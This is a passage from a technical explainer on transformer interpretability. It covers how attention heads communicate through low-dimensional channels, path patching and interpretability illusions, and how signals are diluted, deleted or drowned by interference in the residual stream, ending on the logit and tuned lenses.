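A weakness of this method is that the $u_k$ are computed from the writer alone. If the reader uses a mixture of ten of these directions, none of the ten may stand out. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) gives a reason to expect better alignment, at least in the query-key matrix. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the one that gives two vectors the highest attention score has singular vectors in the directions of those two vectors. Training a head to attend to a particular pair should therefore move one component of its query-key matrix towards those directions.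 *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports such alignment in trained models.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures how queries and keys vary together in two conditions that differ in only one feature, then subtracts one measurement from the other. On a task built from known features, this recovered the number of dimensions each feature occupies and the subspace it lies in.

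### The channels that the scores pick out

Merullo and colleagues found that, without the decomposition, head pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. With the decomposition, part 2 of inhibition head 8.6 (written 8.6.2) scored five standard deviations above the average part when compared against the queries of head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part, so each reaches 9.9 through a one-dimensional channel.

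The duplicate-token head communicates with the inhibition heads through a two-dimensional channel made of parts 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. When the researchers inserted repeats into long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

In the test of key composition between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, no part of 4.11 stood out. The two heads are probably still connected, given how highly 4.11 ranked in Wang's analysis. A likely explanation is that this signal carries more information. Marking a token as a repeat takes only one or two numbers, but an induction head depends on which of 50,000 tokens came before, and representing that takes many more directions. Looking for an outlying part therefore works best for signals with few possible values.

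A part can also score highly but have no role in the task under study. Part 8.3.0 has the strongest connection to 9.9's queries of any part in the model, but removing it changes the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to pick out plausible next words. In a small test with verbs and nouns, it gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suit the verb and about 5% to nouns that don't. Adding its direction to the stream raised 9.9's attention from 9% to 12% on average for the words 8.3 had picked out, but the results were inconsistent across examples.

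### Removing the signal and setting it by hand

The simplest causal test is to set one $\sigma_k$ to zero and run the model. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though the effect was small for head 7.3. A 7–14% drop is large for one of 64 parts in one of four heads that do similar work.

In the more informative reverse test, Merullo and colleagues kept only one part of each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring part, and to 0.04 when they kept the strongest part. The direction in which a head writes most strongly is therefore a poor guide to what a later component reads from it.

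They then replaced a head's output with $\alpha u_k$ for various values of $\alpha$. Since $u_k$ comes from the weights, this output contains no information about the prompt. They used 200 prompts, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Negative values of $\alpha$ along 8.10.1 made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and positive values made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The sign of the signal therefore encodes a position in the order of names. Scaling 8.3.0 or the output of random heads didn't have this effect.

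### Three dimensions that index a list

A sign is enough to distinguish two names, but not the items in a longer list. Merullo and colleagues built a task in which a prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

Setting one inhibition part could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object in the list. Setting the top parts of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together gave a three-dimensional space, which was tested on a grid from −100 to 100 along each axis. Each region of this space directed head 9.9 to a different position in the list. A new wedge-shaped region appeared for each added object, but at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

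The researchers then set the three values to fall within a region that matched the position of the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four.

This intervention shows that later computation follows the index, but not that the model could find the answer's position by itself, since the intervention supplies it. Even with the right region supplied, accuracy at eight objects was only 51%, so the model's failure on long lists is not just a failure to choose the index. The channel itself also seems to have limited capacity. Larger OPT and Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly, and nobody has established that they use the same mechanism.

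### Path patching

Setting a signal by hand tests whether a reader responds to it, while path patching tests whether the reader normally gets it from a particular writer. Path patching needs two prompts that differ in the relevant variable, such as the sentence about Tom and Sara and a version where no name repeats because Ann throws the ball.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output. Let $o$ be the writer's output on the original prompt and $o'$ its output on the other.
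2. Run the original prompt again, but give the reader $x + (o' - o)$ in place of its normal input $x$. All components between the two keep their original outputs, so only the direct path changes. To test query composition, make this change only in the input to the reader's queries.
3. Let the reader and all later layers compute normally, and measure the change in the logit difference. (Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Here the difference is Sara's logit minus Tom's.)

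We can narrow the test to a direction $u$ by adding only $u u^\top (o' - o)$. If this changes the answer about as much as the full replacement does, and adding only the remainder $(I - uu^\top)(o' - o)$ changes it little, then $u$ carries the signal on this path.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to look for the same mechanism in Pythia-160m. They found one inhibition head, 6.6, that affects mover head 9.5 mostly through a single part, 6.6.2. Adding this part to the head at earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

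*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) applied the method to two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, alongside a second method that disables attention in a window of layers. Both methods pointed to attention in the middle layers. The path patching ignored changes in attention patterns. That is reasonable for finding which outputs matter to the prediction, but it would miss a connection like the one from 7.9 to 9.9, which works entirely by changing where 9.9 attends.

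### What to compare the edit with

Almost any large change to the stream does some harm, so an effect has to be compared with a control. The usual control is a random direction of equal norm, but this is a weak test. On average, only 64/768 of a random vector's squared length, about 8%, lies in the dimensions that a GPT-2 head's queries can read. Random directions also lie partly where attention heads write very little. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that about 60% of directions hold 99% of the variance of attention outputs.

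A stricter control draws random directions from those the same reader can use. Franco and Crovella chose random singular vectors of the reading head from those it wasn't using on that prompt. They matched the number of directions but not the length of the edit. The random edits were probably shorter, because the method selects writers that project strongly onto the directions the head was using. Rescaling both edits to the same length would rule out length as the reason for any difference in their effects.

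The choice of control also matters when comparing weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the overlap among attention heads' read subspaces, and among their write subspaces, with that of random matrices weighted by the same data. The effects that remained after this comparison were very weak.

Three more comparisons are worth making:

- **Other heads.** Apply an edit of the same size to heads in the same layer that have no known role in the task.
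- **Ordinary text.** Measure the loss on text unrelated to the task. If it rises sharply, the edit has damaged something general, as deleting the two positional directions did in the Pythia models. A short edit is no guarantee against this.
- **The opposite edit.** If removing a signal lowers performance, strengthening it should usually raise performance. Franco and Crovella found this for most of the connections they tested.

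Where we make the edit also matters, because changing the writer's output affects every later reader. To test a single connection, we change only the input of one reader. For some connections into mover head 9.6, removing the signal from the head's input lowered its attention score as expected but improved the model's answers, so a connection can be real without helping the task.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

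A well-controlled edit can still mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't use that direction for the variable in question.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later component reads it, so it is disconnected. Later components do read the second, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. Let $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 0)$. Replacing $b$ with $a$ doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Now patch only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

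$$b' = b + (v \cdot a - v \cdot b)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and this changes the output. The patch has created this signal from a difference that normally doesn't affect the output.

This can easily happen inside an MLP layer. GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons per layer write to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to control the answer in the indirect-object task. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts, patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

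Matching the length of the edit doesn't help. In the example, the edit $(1,1)$ is shorter than the natural difference $(2,0)$, and *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along one direction cannot be longer than the difference it comes from.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful, and in some cases they clearly are. For example, if the activations were $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (-1, -1)$, the same $v$ would still include the disconnected coordinate, but patching along $v$ would give exactly $a$. A direction that is dormant on one pair of prompts may also carry the variable on others. Makelov and colleagues allow that two subspaces could both carry the variable and normally cancel out, but they think it implausible that this happens in so many layers.

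The two numerical cases suggest a test that works regardless of who is right, which is to remove from $v$ everything that the reader can't read and patch along what remains. In both cases this leaves $(0, 1)$. In the first, $a$ and $b$ have the same component along that direction, so the patch does nothing. In the second, the patch still works. For a query connection, removing the unreadable part means projecting $v$ onto the 64 dimensions that the reader's queries use.

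Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than patches inside an MLP, and they found and validated a stream direction for name position. But patching that direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. A larger effect than the whole-state patch is therefore a warning sign of an illusion but doesn't prove there is one.

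Merullo and colleagues answered the objection by patching their inhibition channels between nearly identical prompts. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name on 35% of prompts. With a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for the task, the logit difference fell by 111.5% and the model switched on 45.1% of prompts. Illusory directions can have large effects too, so there is better evidence that the model uses the channels in the fact that they came from the weights rather than from a search for the effect, that the heads' outputs along them normally take opposite signs for the two name orders, and that the channels alone kept inhibition at 0.3.

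### Starting from where a head attends

The Talking Heads method depends on knowing which two heads to examine. Franco and Crovella start from a single reader and one prompt, and ask which signals made the head attend where it did. Decomposing the query-key matrix as $M = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ splits the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ into 64 terms:

$$x_t^\top M x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_t)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

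The method discards the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and keeps the rest. Usually 20 or fewer remain, and often just two or three. The set is small partly because this rule lets negative terms cancel many of the positive ones. Stronger evidence is that a head tends to use the same directions from prompt to prompt. The inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six, and the previous-token head 4.11 uses mainly one. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected if it compares whole tokens.

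The next step is to project every earlier head's output onto the directions that remain. Many earlier heads seemed to contribute to 9.9's queries when all 64 directions were used, but with only the selected ones, 8.6 stood out, along with 7.3 and 7.9. Repeating this backwards from three mover heads on 256 prompts gave a map of the circuit. Its most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads that the search could have reached. Removing the signals on individual connections usually lowered performance, even though the stream after an edit to one reader's input generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.

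However, a high score doesn't guarantee attention, because a head's attention weights depend on how each score compares with the others. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) therefore uses a relative measure. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines it as the score for one position minus the average score for the others. This measure is still a sum over directions and writers. Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of writers and the smallest subspace such that, without those writes, the head would not have attended to that position. They also found signals that make heads attend to the first token, which many heads do when there is no useful information to move.

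Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made the selection more precise. They treat each pair of a writer and a direction as a separate candidate, estimate its effect on the actual attention weight, and remove candidates in order until the weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, this reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals use a single direction. The method also works with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. Merullo and colleagues could not analyze query and key composition in models with this encoding.

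The method traces a separate circuit for each prompt, so it can reveal differences that are lost in averages. In GPT-2 small, the signals into head 9.9 have negative cosine similarity between the two name orders. A one-dimensional channel that changes sign with the name order would produce this result, which fits the earlier findings. But the signals further upstream differ too. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item of a pair, while in the other order the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in different languages use many of the same heads but partly different signals. A direction that passes every test on one kind of prompt may therefore fail on another, even between the same two heads.

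The meaning of the signals is harder to establish, especially in the larger model. Language models wrote a short description of each signal and judged whether the description fitted. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. When an MLP layer writes a signal, the trace stops there, because the method doesn't identify which earlier components caused the MLP to write it.

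## Checking that a signal survives the layers in between

A component can write along exactly the direction that a later component reads, and the later component may still receive almost nothing, because every layer in between adds to the stream. Suppose the writer adds a signal of strength $s$ along $w$, and the reader, many layers later, reads along the unit vector $r$. RMSNorm divides the stream $x$ by $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, so the reader receives

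$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x\|}\Big((1-\delta)\,s\,(r\cdot w)+\sum_j s_j\,(r\cdot u_j)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of the signal that later components have subtracted, and the $s_j u_j$ are the other signals in the stream. The reading can fail because $\|x\|$ has grown (dilution), because $\delta$ is close to 1 (deletion), or because the sum over the other signals outweighs the one we care about (interference). Each failure has different symptoms, and fixing one may not fix the others.

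### Dilution by a growing stream

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the stream gets about 4.5% longer with each layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found this by recording the stream's norm at every layer for dozens of prompts. The rate held from about layer 5 to layer 41. If no component touches a signal, its size relative to the stream therefore falls to

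$$\frac{1}{1.045^{20}} \approx 0.41$$

after 20 layers, and to about 0.21 after 36. GPT-2 small packs more growth into fewer layers. Its stream becomes about eight times longer between the first layer and the last, so an untouched early signal ends up with an eighth of its original relative size.

For the stream to grow exponentially, later layers have to write longer vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case in which every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths then add up, so the norm after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt{L}$, and a signal would keep 71% of its size relative to the stream between layers 20 and 40.

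Heimersheim and Turner found evidence that at least part of the residual stream's growth is built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the norms of the heads' output-value matrices rise with depth at about the same rate as the norms of the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size to the MLPs, the outputs also grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer output perpendicular to it has to be $\sqrt{1.045^2-1} = 0.30$ times as long as the stream.

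Why training produces this growth is less clear. Heimersheim and Turner's best guess is that normalisation makes old signals hard to cancel but easy to overshadow, so models write new signals slightly larger. *SiameseNorm* (2026) instead treats the growth as a problem, arguing that later layers must learn ever larger outputs to affect a stream whose norm is already large, which limits how much of the model's depth is useful. Both explanations fit the measurements.

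The pattern also appears in newer models. *SiameseNorm* reports near-exponential growth in models that normalise before each read, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats it as well known. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that each layer's output is a steady fraction of the stream's length in the first half of the network and a noticeably smaller fraction from around the middle. A steady fraction implies exponential growth, so old signals probably fade faster in the first half than in the second, though signals written in the second half start out smaller relative to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of rotation. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 50 by only about 6.

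The division scales the signal and the interference equally, so it destroys no information. A reader 20 layers later could restore the original reading with weights 2.4 times as large, and training can produce such weights because the growth is fairly predictable. If the reader's weights don't compensate, dilution can make it miss the signal. For example, a ReLU neuron with an offset of −0.6 responds to a reading of 1 but not to 0.41. Scale also matters when we patch across layers. A vector copied from layer 25 of GPT-2 XL into layer 5 is about 2.4 times too long for that layer, so we should rescale it before interpreting the result.

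We can check whether a read failed because the signal was too weak by multiplying everything the reader receives by a constant. If the reader then responds correctly, its threshold was too high for the diluted signal. If its response is as erratic as before, interference is the more likely cause, because multiplying the input enlarges the interference too.

Some training methods limit the growth. *LayerRoPE* lists several, including LayerNorm Scaling, which divides each layer's normalised input by roughly the square root of the layer's number, and Peri-Norm, which normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream.

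### Deletion by later components

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might clear old signals from the stream to make room for new ones. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the stream $x$, they computed the projection ratio:

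$$\text{PR}(x,b)=\frac{x\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio is about 1 if the output is fully present and about 0 if it is gone. We don't divide by the length of the stream, so the ratio falls if the output is deleted but not if it is only diluted.

Across 300 text samples, the output of head L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0) kept a ratio near 1 until the end of layer 1. The median ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and their combined median contribution was −0.907.

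Janiak and colleagues next tested whether these heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the input to the six heads' values and changing nothing else. The heads then stopped writing the negative of that output, and the projection ratio after the layer's attention stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this direct connection. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components probably contribute to the erasure.

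Normalisation makes exact deletion difficult. An eraser receives $s\,w/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the factor by which normalisation divides the stream, and writes $-c\,s\,w/\sigma$ with a fixed gain $c$. It cancels the signal completely only if $c=\sigma$, but $\sigma$ varies from token to token. If $\sigma$ is 20% above $c$, 17% of the signal survives. If it is 20% below, the eraser overshoots and leaves −25%. In GELU-4L, the middle half of the samples had combined contributions between −1.13 and −0.70. This effect may contribute to that spread.

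The projection ratio is also noisy. An unrelated stream has a typical projection ratio of $\|x\|/(\|b\|\sqrt{d})$. If the stream has ten times the norm of the writer's output and $d = 512$, this typical ratio is 0.44, so a ratio of 0.4 on a single prompt is compatible with complete deletion. We should therefore compute the ratio over many prompts and compare it with the ratio for outputs from other prompts.

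### When an erased output gets credit for the answer

Direct logit attribution, a common way of explaining predictions, multiplies a component's output by the matrix that produces the final predictions, to see which tokens the output favours. This skips all later layers, so the result can be misleading if one of them deletes part or all of the output.

In GELU-4L, the attribution to L0H2 correlated at −0.70 with the attribution to the erasers' response to it. On average, the erasers removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on the gap between the model's two top predictions. Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which L0H2 appeared, by attribution, to support the correct answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed support for "bottom" hardly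 changed. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and later heads cancel much of that push. The same replacement strongly changed the attributions of four other heads, as expected if they were using the prompt.

Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions with patching. They also recommend using prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token averages out. A signal that is missing from the final stream may still have affected the output, because any component between the one that wrote it and the one that erased it could have read it. For example, if layer 2 deletes the signal, a component in layer 1 could have read it, but one in layer 3 could not.

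The study covers one head in one small model. It shows L0H2's output being written and later erased, but doesn't identify what reads that output in between or show that another signal uses the freed space. The name "memory management" therefore describes a plausible but unproven purpose.

### Signs of deletion in other models

Heimersheim and Turner's measurements are indirect evidence that deletion is more widespread. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the stream gets shorter in later layers. Adding an output $v$ to the stream $x$ changes its squared length by $2x\cdot v+\|v\|^2$, so the stream can shrink only if $v$ has a large enough component opposite to $x$. The stream at the first token position in GPT-2 XL also becomes very long and then shrinks. Nothing precedes that token, so its stream is nearly the same on every prompt, and the model can learn the exact amount to subtract.

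*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* applies a similar idea to whole layers. It computes the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream, and interprets negative values as the layer erasing what is in the stream and positive values as strengthening it. The measure is coarse because a layer that deletes one signal and strengthens another can score zero.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how well writes survive in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A write made before the second layer kept a tenth of its direction by the final prediction, while a write in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Much of the early loss occurred because the bottom two layers removed the input token from the directions that represent tokens and stored it elsewhere in the stream. A low projection ratio, the fraction of the direction kept,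 can therefore mean that a layer has rewritten the signal in other directions rather than destroyed it. If a simple classifier can still recover the variable from the whole stream, the information has survived.

Many components can also delete a signal together, each removing a little. Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the stream it received, and that all of the layer's components contribute to this map. If such a map subtracts just 10% of a signal in every layer, 12% remains after 20 layers. To detect this, we need to track the projection ratio through all the layers, not just search for one component that writes a large negative contribution.

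### The noise in a single reading

A signal can arrive at full strength and still be unreadable because of the other signals in the stream. Suppose the stream carries $m$ unrelated signals of length 1 in random directions. Each adds $r\cdot u_j$ to the reading. As with composition scores, the squared overlap between $r$ and a random direction averages $1/d$. The overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cross terms average to zero and the variances add:

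$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m r\cdot u_j\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}\big[(r\cdot u_j)^2\big]=\frac{m}{d}$$

The typical noise is therefore $\sqrt{m/d}$. With $d=768$ and $m=50$, the noise is 0.26, so a signal of strength 1 read along its own direction is almost four times as large.

A factor of four still allows many errors. If a neuron fires whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, noise alone will trigger it about 2.5% of the time. In a layer with 3,072 such neurons, about 77 would fire when their signal is absent. Reducing these false alarms to one in a thousand per neuron would limit the stream to about 20 unrelated signals.

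When the signals have different strengths, the noise is $\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2/d}$. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this is close to $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about $s\sqrt{d}/\|x\|$. Growth in random directions therefore destroys information, although dividing by the norm does not. If such growth makes the stream 2.4 times longer, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 falls to about 1.6, and larger read weights can't restore it. Growth is harmless only if it is perpendicular to the direction being read.

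Trained directions aren't random, so the noise can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. For example, Wang's avoidant pairs of heads overlap less than chance. Oskin found that the 12-layer model mostly uses the same quarter or so of the stream's width at every depth. For a component that reads from that quarter, the effective $d$ is about 192, so the noise from 50 signals doubles to 0.51. Most other directions have much less noise. Oskin installed an attention head that marked a chosen token and a neuron two layers above it that read the mark. A random direction was enough to carry the signal between them, because nothing else in the model was oriented to read it.

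For a real pair of components, measuring the noise is better than calculating it. We run the model on texts where the signal is absent, record the standard deviation of the reading, and compare it with the average change in the reading when the signal is present. The texts should resemble those on which the connection has to work, because the number and kind of competing signals depend on the text.

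A non-linearity can remove some of this noise. Suppose one dimension $h$ stores feature A as a positive number and feature B as a negative one. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers A and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers B, with errors only when both are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error of such a decoder becomes negligible as the features become rarer, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. An MLP neuron can therefore filter out interference that a linear read, such as the one that produces a head's values, would pass on.

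### Interference weights in a one-layer model

The noise formula assumes random directions, but interference can be studied exactly in a model small enough to measure every connection. To do this, Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has no normalisation, so its virtual weights don't vary with the input.

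They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a term for the transcoder's error. They then multiplied out the matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights, one for each connection between tokens, positions, features and predictions. The weights that run directly from the input to the predictions form a 5,120 × 4,096 matrix, with about 21 million entries. But these connections all pass through the 256-dimensional stream, so the matrix has rank at most 256. Training therefore can't set its entries independently, and a change that improves one connection also alters others.

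One of these side effects appears when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight worsens any prediction it affects. The model still predicts "E" because the scores from its different paths are added together. The direct path, the attention path and the MLP path each rank a different wrong token first, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

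Turner, Wu and Batson distinguish a weight's effectiveness from its helpfulness. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $a$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. A large weight does little if the token is already very unlikely. With $a=1$, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.000002 nats, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.026. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

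A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. In every group of connections, the most effective weights were helpful and had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was about 8% of the total help. Interference seems to survive training mainly where it has little influence on the output.

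The researchers then removed weights from the least effective upwards:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the same share of weights, but choosing the smallest ones, did much more damage. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, seriously impaired performance even with the better ranking.

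A large virtual weight can thus be unused or harmful. But the expanded model isn't just noise, since almost half of the sampled weights helped on average, many of them very slightly. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that better-chosen features would allow a sparser description.

The experiment isolates interference by leaving out normalisation and using only one layer. It therefore can't show how normalisation dilutes the reading, or whether noise accumulates over depth as later layers take in the errors of earlier ones and add to them.

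### Noise across several steps

When a computation has several steps, each step after the first has to work with the errors from the one before. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) studied this in *Circuits in Superposition* by packing many small networks into one large network. Their calculation for several layers was wrong, and the errors in their construction would have grown too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected the calculation and changed the construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

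Suppose the large network has $D$ neurons per layer and contains $T$ small circuits, each with $n$ neurons per layer. Together the circuits need $Tn$ neurons per layer, which is more than $D$, so they have to share neurons. Only $z$ circuits are active on a given input.

1. In the first layer, the active circuits spill into inactive ones, because they use some of the same neurons. The error is about $\sqrt{zn/D}$, which has the same form as $\sqrt{m/d}$.
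2. In the second layer, the weights of the inactive circuits process this spillover, since weights are present whether or not their circuit is active. Part of the result returns to the active circuits as noise.
3. Each further layer repeats the exchange.

If nothing stopped it, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tn/D}$ per layer. With four times as many circuit neurons as real neurons, the error would double at each layer, so 0.05 would grow to 1.6 after five layers.

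The corrected construction prevents this with the flat part of the ReLU. The neurons of an inactive circuit stay far enough below their threshold that a small error leaves their output at exactly zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. From the second layer on, the error in an active circuit at layer $\ell$ is about

$$\sqrt{(\ell-1)\,\frac{zTn^2}{D^2}}$$

so it grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. The price is a limit on the number of circuits. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the network can fit about $D^2/(z^2n^2)$ of them, whereas the number of features it could merely store grows exponentially with $D$. A stream that can hold a variable therefore doesn't necessarily have the capacity to compute with it over many layers.

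*Rotations in Superposition* (2025), a follow-up, tested the construction with hand-written weights. Each small circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector six times, provided that an on-off signal was 1. The on-off signal was needed because a plain rotation has no flat region and passes on every error. Copying the signal from layer to layer with one ReLU, $\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-1)$, maps $1+\epsilon$ to $1+2\epsilon$, so the error doubles in each layer. Two ReLUs solve the problem:

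$$f(\alpha)=\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(2\alpha-1.5)$$

This function is 0 for any $\alpha$ below 0.25 and 1 for any $\alpha$ above 0.75, so it removes all errors smaller than 0.25. It works because the signal has only two valid values. The same method can't remove errors from the vector being rotated, because any flat region would also erase real differences between vectors.

Even so, the network had trouble with about 500 circuits of four neurons each when $D=1{,}000$, only twice as many as would fit without sharing neurons. In a comment on the post, one of its authors says that the framework works when $T(n/D)^2$ is below 0.004. For these values of $n$ and $D$, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which could each have had their own neurons. The favourable scaling may therefore appear only in much wider networks.

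Errors don't have to accumulate, though. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks with dedicated error-correction layers can emulate certain wider circuits to any polynomial depth. These layers take up depth that the model could otherwise use for the computation itself.

These constructions are MLPs with weights chosen by hand, and Linsefors and Bushnaq's has no residual stream, although they expect a modified version to work with one. They show how noise can spread and what it takes to contain it, but not how much it affects trained language models. Testing this requires at least two layers of computation, or one layer with noise added to its input. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors trained one-layer toy models with and without added noise. Each circuit learned to use a small share of the neurons only when noise was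 added, as the theory predicts for a network that has to keep noise from spreading.

Language models may also avoid much of the problem by having fewer independent circuits than the number of facts they know would suggest. For example, *Rotations in Superposition* considers the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris. Both lookups return "Paris", so they could share neurons instead of interfering with each other. Bushnaq adds that in very early attempts to split GPT-2 small's weights into independent pieces, the pieces rarely outnumbered the neurons in a layer. If this result holds, $Tn/D$ is at most about 1 for such pieces, and the noise would not multiply from layer to layer even without active correction.

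## Checking that different layers use the same encoding

A signal can reach a later layer at full strength and still be useless if that layer reads the same information from a different direction. Layers 8 and 20 may both represent "Peru", but a component that responds to layer 20's version may not respond to layer 8's. The strongest tests for such a mismatch change the stream and check whether later components respond as they should, while the weakest only read it.

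### Reading middle layers with the output matrix

The simplest test assumes that every layer uses the encoding of the last one. In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, proposed applying the output matrix $W_U$, which normally produces the final predictions, to the stream in the middle of the model:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If "Mars" ranks first at layer 30 of 50, the stream there already points along the direction that the model uses at the end to predict "Mars". A negative result is less informative, because layer 30 may contain no information about Mars or may encode it in another direction.

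*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt where the model gets from "Mars" to the answer "red", the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered by percentage of depth). A lens that corrects for changes between layers showed "color" there, so those layers did hold something readable.

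The logit lens also can't find a concept that has no word of its own in the vocabulary, and a word it does find may not affect the answer.

### What a learned correction says about drift

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption of a fixed encoding. It learns a correction for each layer,

$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell$$

and then applies the output matrix to $x'_\ell$. Training chooses $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the resulting prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. If layer 10 and the last layer hold the same information in different directions, $W_{10}$ can rotate it into place. An improvement over the logit lens is therefore a hint of drift.

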